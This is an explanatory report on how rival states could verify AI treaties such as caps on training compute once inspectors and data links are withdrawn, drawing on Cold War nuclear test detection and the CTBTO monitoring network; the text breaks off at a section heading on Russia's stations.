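# AI verification between hostile states: which methods keep working after inspectors and data exchanges are gone

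## What has to be verified, and how hostility interrupts it

AI verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might cap the size of the models each side trains, or require safety tests before a model is released. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Because confidence comes in degrees, a method can be useful even if a determined cheater might evade it.

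States want verification because a government that limits its own AI work may fall behind a rival that only promised to do the same. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for each side only when it has enough confidence that the other faces limits too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that one-sided restraint provides very little safety against some dangers. If a carelessly built system would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, it hardly matters which country built it.

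Most of the proposed methods need help from the inspected state. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification on the whole, but they still conclude that it will need "some participation from monitored countries". A government can withdraw its participation when relations go bad. It can send inspectors home, unplug equipment and stop answering letters. Decades of experience with nuclear tests help show how much the verifying state can still find out after that, but for AI there are only designs, prototypes and tests to go by.

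### A treaty on the size of training runs

Suppose two rival states sign a treaty under which neither will train an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each gives the other a list of its data centres and the number of AI chips in each, and the two states inspect each other.

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In a training run, the developer's computers set the weights by repeatedly feeding data through the model, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly. The run's compute is the total number of multiplications and additions it performs. AI chips are processors that perform many of these operations at once, and a large run links thousands of them to work as one machine.

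A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time averages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Ten thousand such chips would take roughly nine and a half months, and thirty thousand would take a little over three. Faster chips shorten these times, but a run at the threshold is still an industrial undertaking, which is why people think a verifying state could find it.

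Laws already use compute thresholds. Scher and Thiergart cite the European Union's AI Act and the 2023 American executive order on AI, which required reporting above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A compute threshold is an imperfect proxy for danger because better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifying state could prove that a model stayed under the limit and still need a separate analysis of whether the limit makes anybody safer.

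### Two questions

Baker and colleagues break the problem into two questions that any scheme has to answer. Are the declared uses of AI chips what the inspected state claims they are? Are there any undeclared uses?

Under the example treaty, the inspected state might report that one of its sites spent the spring training a weather model with 3 × 10^24 operations. The verifying state would want to know whether the run happened as described. If the treaty also regulated what models may do, the verifying state would also want to know whether the finished model has the properties its owner claims.

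A state can hide undeclared uses in two places. One is a known data centre, where some of the chips do work that appears in no report. The usual answer is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifying state checks the register, and the two then work out whether enough chip time remains unexplained for a forbidden run. A site with 30,000 of the chips just described has about 11 million chip-days in a year. A forbidden run needs 2.9 million, so the inspected state has to account for nearly three quarters of the site's chip time. That share rises as the state declares more chips. If it owns ten such sites and can spread a run across them, it has to account for more than 97% of the total.

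The second hiding place is a site missing from the list, or several small, scattered ones. Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, in which groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places share one large run. Six such groups would cross the example threshold in about three months, so they suggest that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring.

A verification scheme is of limited use unless it can establish both what the declared sites are doing and whether secret sites exist. Even perfect records from every declared site don't rule out a secret one.

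### Four terms from cryptography

Several of the technical methods borrow from cryptography, and four terms recur.

A hash is a string of fixed length, often 64 characters, that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash.

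A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer uses a private key to produce signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. The signature is reliable only while the private key stays secret, because anyone who copies the key can sign any message as its owner.

A commitment is a published value that ties its author to a record without disclosing the record. For example, the inspected state could add a long random number to its training log and publish a hash of the result on 1 March. The random number prevents the verifying state from guessing the log's contents and checking its guesses against the hash. If the inspected state hands over the log and the random number in September, the verifying state can recompute the hash and learn whether the log has changed since March. It cannot learn whether the log was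 true in March, because a false log can be hashed in the same way.

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own location, software or activity. An AI chip might attest that it is in a certain region or running a certain program. The signature shows only which key signed the statement. The statement is reliable if the device measured correctly and the key never left the device. Scher and Thiergart regard key theft as the main security problem for chips that report their location.

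Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points out that current cryptographic methods let a developer prove to outsiders that an event took place without exposing the model's weights or data. This is an advantage between rivals, because an inspector who sees enough of a data centre to check a claim may also see enough to steal secrets. But such a proof covers only the computation submitted for it, not a second one run in another building.

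### What a method depends on

Each method leans on something that the inspected state, or sometimes a third party, can take away. There are six such dependencies:

1. People on site. Inspectors can count chips and set up cameras without any new technology, provided that someone lets them in.
2. A data link. A chip's attestation, or the picture from a camera, has to leave the country before it is of use to anyone outside.
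3. Equipment that the host could disable. This includes cameras, seals, power meters and devices that copy the traffic between chips.
4. Earlier calibration. Some measurements make sense only to someone who has previously compared them with known cases.
5. A supply of parts. Sensors fail, and data centres replace their chips.
6. The host's honesty. A list of data centres is a claim by the state that wrote it.

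Calibration is the least obvious of these. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from a data centre's power consumption whether it is training a model or doing something else, particularly if the operator wants to mislead. They think temporary access to the code might make this feasible, because inspectors could then match power readings to known work. A verifying state that did this while relations were good keeps the knowledge after they worsen, but that knowledge becomes outdated as the host installs new chips and writes new software.

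Trade policy can also cut off the supply of parts while the treaty is still working. Scher and Thiergart's two ways of locating chips, inspection and attestation, both rely on control of the chip supply chain. Inspection fails if the host can smuggle in uncounted chips, and attestation fails if new chips arrive without the right mechanism.

A sensible verifying state never counts on honesty, which sets it apart from the other five. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, accepts self-reporting by developers as part of existing rules but says it does not replace outside oversight. Even a dishonest declaration is useful, because later evidence can contradict it. If a satellite finds a large data centre that is missing from the declaration, the verifying state has caught a treaty violation before it knows what the chips inside are doing.

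Most designs depend on several of these at once. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with serious effort. One scheme they describe would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, to run computations on sensitive records without exposing them. That requires people to install and vet the hardware, parts to maintain it, a host that leaves it switched on, and a way to get the results out. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and list only one, national intelligence, as possibly feasible without the other side's consent. Intelligence is part of what arms-control treaties call national technical means, the satellites, sensors and agencies a state can use without permission from the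 state it observes.

### Four stages of hostility

Relations can deteriorate in any order, but it helps to divide the decline into four stages according to what the verifying state loses.

| Stage | What happens | What the verifying state loses | What it still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talks stop | A forum for disputes and for agreeing changes; possibly the supply of parts | Inspectors, data links, equipment, calibration |
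| 2 | The host expels inspectors | People on site, and with them repairs and fresh calibration | Data links, equipment, old calibration |
| 3 | The host cuts data links but leaves equipment in place | Current readings | Equipment that may still be recording; old calibration |
| 4 | The host removes or disables equipment, or war begins | The equipment, and perhaps the records stored in it | Old calibration, records and commitments already received, national technical means |

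Stage 1 looks harmless but gradually weakens verification. Inspectors still make their rounds, but if the host replaces its chips with a new type, the two sides no longer meet to agree on how to monitor it. After stage 2, the monitoring equipment runs unattended. Nobody repairs a camera that fails, and the verifying state cannot easily tell a fault from sabotage.

Stage 3 applies only to methods that store what they measure. A sensor can keep recording for months while nobody outside can read it, but the recording is useful only if someone later recovers it and can tell whether the host has tampered with it. At stage 4, even later recovery may be impossible. The host cannot alter a hash that the verifying state has already received, but it still has the log from which the hash was computed, and a host at war is unlikely to hand that log over.

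Time matters as well as access. Suppose inspectors leave the example state in March after concluding that a site with 30,000 chips was doing nothing forbidden. By mid-June, the site could have started and finished a run of 10^26 operations. What the inspectors learned about how the site works may still hold in June, but their March finding of compliance is very weak evidence that the host is still complying.

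A crisis may not go through the stages in order. A host might cut the data links while inspectors are still in the country, and a war could begin at stage 4.

### The position in late 2026

No AI treaty with verification exists, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have only begun to talk about AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that the first session took place during a round of trade negotiations.

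A summit in Washington the same week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). It did produce a plan for a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, and for another round of dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The channel is worth having, but it verifies nothing because each side chooses what to report. It depends entirely on the host's honesty, and reports could stop at stage 1.

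In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release; Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

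Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even with an explanation, the promise would be hard to check. Harack and colleagues single out detailed rules on AI-enabled devices in weapons as an area where verification faces severe political obstacles.

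Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an international agreement, with the United States and China leading a coalition, that would restrict the scale of AI training much as the example treaty does. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a research organisation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the problem of turning broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check, then sets out three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, the first would depend mostly on people with access, the second on records and a way to deliver proofs about them, and the third on equipment inside the other side's facilities. If so, each would be vulnerable at a different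 stage of hostility, which is a reason to want more than one. Shih, Song and colleagues write in the hope of constructive dialogue, and they say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Nobody in the field claims that the technical tools are ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority needed years of research. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that a state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until substantial further work had been done. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 1 December 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, still found the tools unready. By its account, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. Once inspectors leave at stage 2, verification would depend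 mostly on what a state can observe from outside.

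## Detecting nuclear tests from outside the country

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's nuclear tests from abroad. The Soviet Union exploded weapons underground at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, and the United States did the same in Nevada. Both relied mainly on seismometers, which record very small movements of the ground. Seismometers could show that a test had happened and roughly where, but the size of the explosion was harder to work out. For years the United States overestimated the size of Soviet tests, and it accused the Soviet Union of cheating based on those estimates.

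### From a tremor to a nuclear test

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. P ("primary") waves arrive first and travel through the body of the Earth as compressions, much as sound travels through air. S waves shake the rock from side to side and move at about 60% of the speed of P waves. Surface waves run along the top of the Earth. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a review of monitoring for the US government, long-distance waves weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source. A state can therefore monitor a large country from stations outside its borders.

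The first step is detection. The ground is never still, because wind, ocean waves and traffic all shake it, and a station has to pick the signal out of this noise. Many stations are arrays, groups of 5 to 30 seismometers spread over several square kilometres. A wave crosses the array in a regular order, so analysts can line up the separate recordings and add them together, which strengthens the wave relative to the noise. The order of arrival also gives the wave's direction. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives an example from 11 July 1985. An array in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

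The next step is to locate the event. A good station picks up tens or even hundreds of signals a day, so analysts first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. A computer then searches for the latitude, longitude, depth and starting time that best fit the waves' arrival times. This normally takes at least three stations. The result is an area on the map, usually an ellipse, where the event probably happened.

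Analysts must then determine whether the event was an explosion. Seismologists document more than 600 earthquakes on an ordinary day. Analysts can rule out most of them by location and depth, since a nuclear test ten kilometres underground is unlikely. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep or in an implausible place for a nuclear test.

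For the rest, analysts compare the strength of different seismic waves. An explosion pushes outward on the rock equally in all directions, which makes strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which makes relatively more S waves and surface waves. Seismologists therefore give an event two magnitudes, m_b from its P waves (body waves) and M_s from its surface waves. If a shallow earthquake and an explosion have the same m_b, the earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times larger, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Magnitudes are logarithmic, so the gap in M_s is 0.8 to 0.9 units. This comparison usually fails much below magnitude 4, because the surface waves are then too weak to measure from far away.

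None of this distinguishes a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. That hardly matters above a kiloton, because industrial explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons happened less than once a year when the Office of Technology Assessment studied them. Mines also tend to fire their charges in rapid sequence, which produces a different signal from a single blast. Radioactive gas or dust provides firmer proof, if any escapes and the wind carries it to a detector. About half the underground tests at Semipalatinsk released some radioactivity, according to Russian papers cited by the National Academy of Sciences.

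### Monitoring without consent

The inspected state plays no part in these steps. Even if it expels inspectors and cuts every data link, the seismic waves from its tests will still reach Norway. A seismometer abroad keeps working through all four stages of hostility unless a war destroys it. Governments relied on this in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but set up no international monitoring system. The nuclear powers used their own national technical means instead.

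Seismic recordings of Soviet nuclear tests continued through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. In *Statistical Study of Soviet Nuclear Explosions*, Jih, Wagner and Shumway (1993) used seismograms from a worldwide network to estimate the yield, or energy, of more than a hundred tests at Semipalatinsk. For a test on 29 September 1968, less than six weeks after Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, they estimated 50 to 53 kilotons, depending on which part of the P wave they measured. Soviet scientists later published a yield of 60 kilotons.

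The same list has twenty explosions at Semipalatinsk from 1980 to 1983. In 1980 the two sides suspended their talks on a complete test ban, and in 1982 the United States said it would not resume them. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and on 23 November Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva. Between the shootdown and the walkout, the network recorded tests on 6 October (71 to 88 kilotons), 26 October (122 to 128) and 20 November (18 to 26). Ringdal and Marshall (1989) used recordings, some of them from British arrays, of 96 presumed nuclear explosions from 1965 to 1988 at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site.

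The yields in Jih and colleagues' list were calculated later, but Western seismologists had detected most of the explosions when they happened. The National Academy of Sciences counts 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1989. When archives from Central Asian stations opened after the Soviet Union broke up, researchers found 26 tests that the distant stations had missed, most of them smaller than a kiloton.

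### Estimating the yield

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides said they were observing the limit from 1976. Stations all over the world could detect an explosion of that size, but it was difficult to tell whether the yield was 150 kilotons or 250.

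Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They first calculate the magnitude at each station with the formula

m_b = log10(A/T) + C

where A is the largest movement of the ground in the first seconds of the P wave, in nanometres, T is the time the wave takes to complete one cycle, and C corrects for the distance from the explosion. They average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield, Y, in kilotons, using a second formula:

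m_b = a + b log10(Y)

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield. With b at 0.75, a tenfold larger explosion raises the magnitude by 0.75. The constant a depends mostly on the rock under the test site. Two sets of published values show how far the sites differ:

| Source | Semipalatinsk | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y) | m_b = 4.05 + 0.75 log10(Y) |
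| Jih and colleagues | m_b = 4.43 + 0.76 log10(Y) | m_b = 3.98 + 0.81 log10(Y) |

The upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. Semipalatinsk stands on old, cold rock that transmits them well. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore has a larger magnitude when measured from abroad than one of the same yield in Nevada. This difference in magnitude, known as the bias, is 0.40 in the first pair of formulas. Jih and colleagues put it at 0.35 for explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons.

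A bias of a third of a magnitude unit causes a large error in kilotons. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula for a Soviet test overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(bias/b). With a bias of 0.35 and b = 0.75, that is 10^0.467, or about 2.9, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. Averaging over more stations does not help, because they all have the same error.

American officials had reason to know this early on. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits P waves well. The Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

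### The accusations under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for bias. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations.

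Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official magnitude correction as 0.2 units and argue that it should have been 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Under their formula for large Nevada explosions, log10(Y) = 1.25 m_b − 4.95, that difference changes the estimated yield (Y) by a factor of about two. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes (m_b) of about 6.2.

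| Correction for bias | Estimated yield at m_b 6.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the official figure | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's figure | 173 kilotons |

From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Among those who believed the charge, estimates of the largest tests ranged from 260 to 800 kilotons, according to *nuclear test detection*, an article from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute.

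Seismologists could check these figures without Soviet help. Surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds are almost unaffected by the hot rock that weakens P waves, so one formula converts their magnitudes to yields at hard-rock sites anywhere. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, used these waves to calibrate the P-wave formula for Semipalatinsk. They chose explosions that had released little of the natural stress in the surrounding rock, since that release can distort surface waves. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons.

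Evernden and Marsh compared P waves and surface waves from 33 Soviet explosions. With the uncorrected Nevada formula, the yields calculated from P waves were three to four times as large as those calculated from surface waves. As a separate check, they used the times at which waves from distant earthquakes reached a station at Semipalatinsk, which Soviet bulletins had published for decades. P waves travel more slowly through the kind of rock that weakens them, and the arrival times also implied a bias of 0.45. A third argument was that the pattern of Soviet yields only made sense for a weapons programme if the bias was large. This is weaker because it depends on the assumption that Soviet and American weapons were alike.

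Even with the full correction, Evernden and Marsh got an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests, and they could say only that they expected the excess to have a seismological explanation. Later work still produced some high estimates, such as the 187 to 221 kilotons that Jih and colleagues list for a test on 27 October 1984. But some scatter is inevitable. If a state fires many shots at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half will measure above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, as did roughly the same number of American tests when it applied the same methods. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

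Officials made the case look stronger by misdescribing this scatter. The government rated its seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300, as though a cheater could use the whole range. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring over 600. A state planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the error and would need a low reading on every oversized test.

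Van der Vink and Paine believe that the Reagan administration used doubts about verification to hold off a complete test ban, which it opposed on other grounds. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group involved in the dispute, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But they quote a former Pentagon official who described much the same strategy in 1988, and the technical case for a larger correction did not depend on their account.

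### The Joint Verification Experiment

The treaty's negotiators had foreseen the problem of calibration. The original protocol required each side to hand over the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, along with other data. But the exchange was to follow ratification, and the United States did not ratify, so the data were not exchanged until June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect. By then the administration had spent most of a decade complaining that it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

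In August and September 1988, the two countries each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. Engineers then calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

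The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX to seismology and called it a direct measurement, but CORRTEX can also be wrong. For a test near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada explosion, which was over the limit. Soviet seismometers thousands of kilometres away gave 140, which the Soviet news agency said was the planned yield. The US government said the test had been legal.

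The Soviet explosion on 14 September gave the Americans the on-site measurements they had lacked, which reportedly put the yield at 115 and 122 kilotons. One seismic study estimated 113 kilotons. Jih and colleagues estimated 112 from P waves recorded abroad, using a formula they had fitted to 19 yields published by Soviet scientists. Their Nevada formula would have given about 360 kilotons for the same magnitude, 6.05.

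A single explosion of known size is enough to fix the constant a for one part of a test site, and several can be used to check b. Sykes and Cifuentes had already shown, four years before the experiment, that the official correction was too small. The experiment added a yield that both governments had measured and neither could easily dispute. In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the Bush administration no longer wrote of likely violations, only of what "past evidence suggested". The Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September.

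### Muffled explosions and detection thresholds

A state can make a nuclear test harder to detect by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Most of the energy then goes into compressing the gas inside instead of crushing and melting rock, so the seismic waves are much weaker. This is called decoupling. American experts proposed it in 1959, and it has been central to arguments about test bans ever since.

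The best evidence that a cavity can muffle a nuclear test is a 1966 American test called Sterling. The United States set off 0.38 kilotons in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and the seismic signal was about 72 times weaker than normal. At that reduction, a 1-kiloton test looks like an unmuffled explosion of about 15 tons. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the signal is only 7 to 10 times weaker at high frequencies, which stations close to the explosion can record.

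Fully muffling, or decoupling, a nuclear test takes a cavity whose volume is proportional to the yield. For 5 kilotons in salt at a depth of about 900 metres, the cavity is a sphere some 73 metres across. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity of about that size at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. The National Research Council reports that the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15, and that stations as far away as Canada recorded it. News reports at the time identified the explosion as a decoupled nuclear test.

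How much a state could hide depends on how small a signal the other side can detect. The National Research Council calculated detection thresholds for the International Monitoring System, the global network that monitors compliance with the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The figures below, for 2007, give the smallest ordinary, unmuffled explosion that at least three of the network's main stations would detect with 90% probability.

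| Area | Magnitude (m_b) | Yield where rock carries waves well | Yield where it carries them poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 0.22 kilotons | 0.56 kilotons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 0.09 kilotons | 0.22 kilotons |

In the parts of Asia where rock carries waves well, a factor of 70 would bring a test of about 6 kilotons down to the threshold. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences calculated a similar figure, 7 kilotons, but rejected it as implausible because the tester would have to dig the cavity in secret, keep radioactive gas from leaking through its walls, avoid a larger yield than planned, and perhaps repeat all this several times to develop a weapon. The Academy concluded that a state could not reliably hide a decoupled test above 1 or 2 kilotons. The seismologists who advised the 2012 review likewise thought that decoupling tests of 1 to 10 kilotons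 by factors of 50 to 100 was not credible for the countries that most concerned the United States.

Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) disputed this in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, replying that well-informed defence experts still disagreed. Robinson was the ambassador who had defended the legality of the Nevada test in 1988. Detecting a very small event also does not prove that it was nuclear. This problem came up again in the 2026 dispute over Lop Nor, China's test site.

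The low thresholds of 2012 also depend a good deal on cooperation, because they reflect many new stations, including some in Russia and China, and those governments could withhold their stations' data. The 1988 figures are a safer guide for monitoring entirely from outside. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that stations beyond the Soviet border could detect ordinary explosions below 1 kiloton and identify them at about 1 kiloton. Against a state trying to evade detection, it had high confidence only above 10 kilotons. Between 1 and 10 kilotons, it wanted stations inside the country, like those American scientists had begun setting up in Kazakhstan in 1986.

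A sensor outside the country keeps working after relations break down, but its readings may be misleading if the two sides never calibrated it together. The rock under a test site stays much the same for centuries, so a single season of cooperation in 1988 improved every later seismic reading and every old one still on file. Calibration against a data centre would go out of date much sooner.

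## Seismic stations on a rival's territory

Identifying Soviet explosions much smaller than a kiloton required instruments near the test site, and installing them required Soviet permission. American scientists first got that permission in 1986. An international network now depends on the consent of dozens of host countries, including Russia and China.

### American instruments at Semipalatinsk

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. By late summer, American scientists were running seismometers on the surface at three places around Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site.

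NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (November 1986) describes the next step, planned for January 1987, in which a team would lower high-frequency seismometers into boreholes 300 feet (about 90 metres) deep, away from surface noise. NRDC expected them to detect test-site explosions of only a few tons, hundreds of times smaller than a kiloton. Stations so close could also record the high-frequency waves that an underground cavity muffles least.

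NRDC put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million. It wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to collect data that would improve estimates of Soviet yields. In October the two sides also agreed to link all six stations by computer with laboratories and offices in both countries.

The American half of the project ran into trouble over visas. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched a nuclear explosion there and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the cable method it wanted Moscow to accept. The Soviet side replied that these seismologists were the wrong delegation for that. NRDC decided to build the Nevada stations anyway and said it could complete the project even if no Soviet scientist ever saw them. In that case, the Academy would have received data from instruments that none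 of its people had examined.

In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet counterparts set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk. Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban*, says the explosions were meant to demonstrate how sensitive the stations were, measure how well high-frequency waves travel through the region's rock, and study how chemical explosions differ from nuclear ones and from earthquakes. Because the scientists fired the charges, both sides knew the size, location and time of each explosion. The experiment also showed that Soviet authorities would let foreigners run instruments and fire explosives beside their main test site, almost a year before the two governments measured each other's tests in the Joint Verification Experiment.

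Private scientists could do this because their agreement committed neither government to anything. Soviet officials could demonstrate openness without giving up a position in the official talks. The Reagan administration opposed a complete test ban, and government-run stations in Kazakhstan would have weakened one of its arguments against a ban. By NRDC's account, Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle criticised the project in public while others in the executive branch quietly encouraged it. NRDC called itself an "honest broker" and offered to hand the project over to the US government, but it was also lobbying. It briefed members of Congress and credits the project with helping to bring about a House vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The measure did not survive negotiations with the Senate.

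Because the arrangement was informal, no treaty obliged the Soviet Union to keep the stations, and the Academy could have sent the Americans home at any time. The work also requires scientists who feel safe travelling to a rival country. In July 2026, Novak reported in *Američkom seizmologu prijeti smrtna kazna u Kini* that the American seismologist Youlin Chen, accused of espionage in China, could face life imprisonment or the death penalty if convicted.

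### How the International Monitoring System works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, provides for a worldwide network of stations of this kind. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, coordinates the network, and local operators look after the stations. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the network's planned size as 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table shows how much of the network was certified as meeting the technical requirements at the end of 2025.

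| Type of station | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, to refine location and size | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

Stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna in near real time, by satellite, mobile network, internet or landline. The centre passes the raw data and its own analysis to the states that have signed the treaty. The traffic averaged 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. Russia and the United States receive recordings from each other's territory through the centre without having to deal with each other, so the exchange can continue if they stop talking at stage 1.

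Recipients also need to know that the data are genuine. Stations sign their data digitally, which exposes any later change but not earlier tampering with the sensor. If the host had quietly moved or disturbed a seismometer, the station would sign a misleading recording. Alarms on the equipment and regular calibration make such tampering harder, and CTBTO lists data surety and calibration among its main engineering concerns for 2025. Recipients can also compare the data with recordings from stations in other countries. A kiloton explosion shakes the ground at many of them, so a false recording from one would stand out, but this check is impossible for a tremor so weak that only one station detects it.

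*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the data centre turns seismic recordings into a bulletin of events. Software continuously compares the average strength of ground movement over a short window with the average over a long one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set level. A second program combines signals from different stations into a list of possible events. Analysts then review the list by hand and publish the events they accept. About 60% of the events in the bulletin come from the automatic list, and analysts find the others by other means.

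The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves it to member states, not the CTBTO, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test (Osugi, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*).

A network like this needs constant repair. In 2025 the CTBTO provided maintenance or technical support to more than 130 stations, some of it remotely, and delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries. Each shipment has to clear the host's customs, so a government that wanted a station to stop working could hold up its spare parts there.

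The network's legal basis is weak too. The treaty enters into force only when all 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network therefore runs provisionally, and only 42 of the 89 host states have an agreement in force with the CTBTO that covers matters such as maintenance.

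### Russia's stations since 2019

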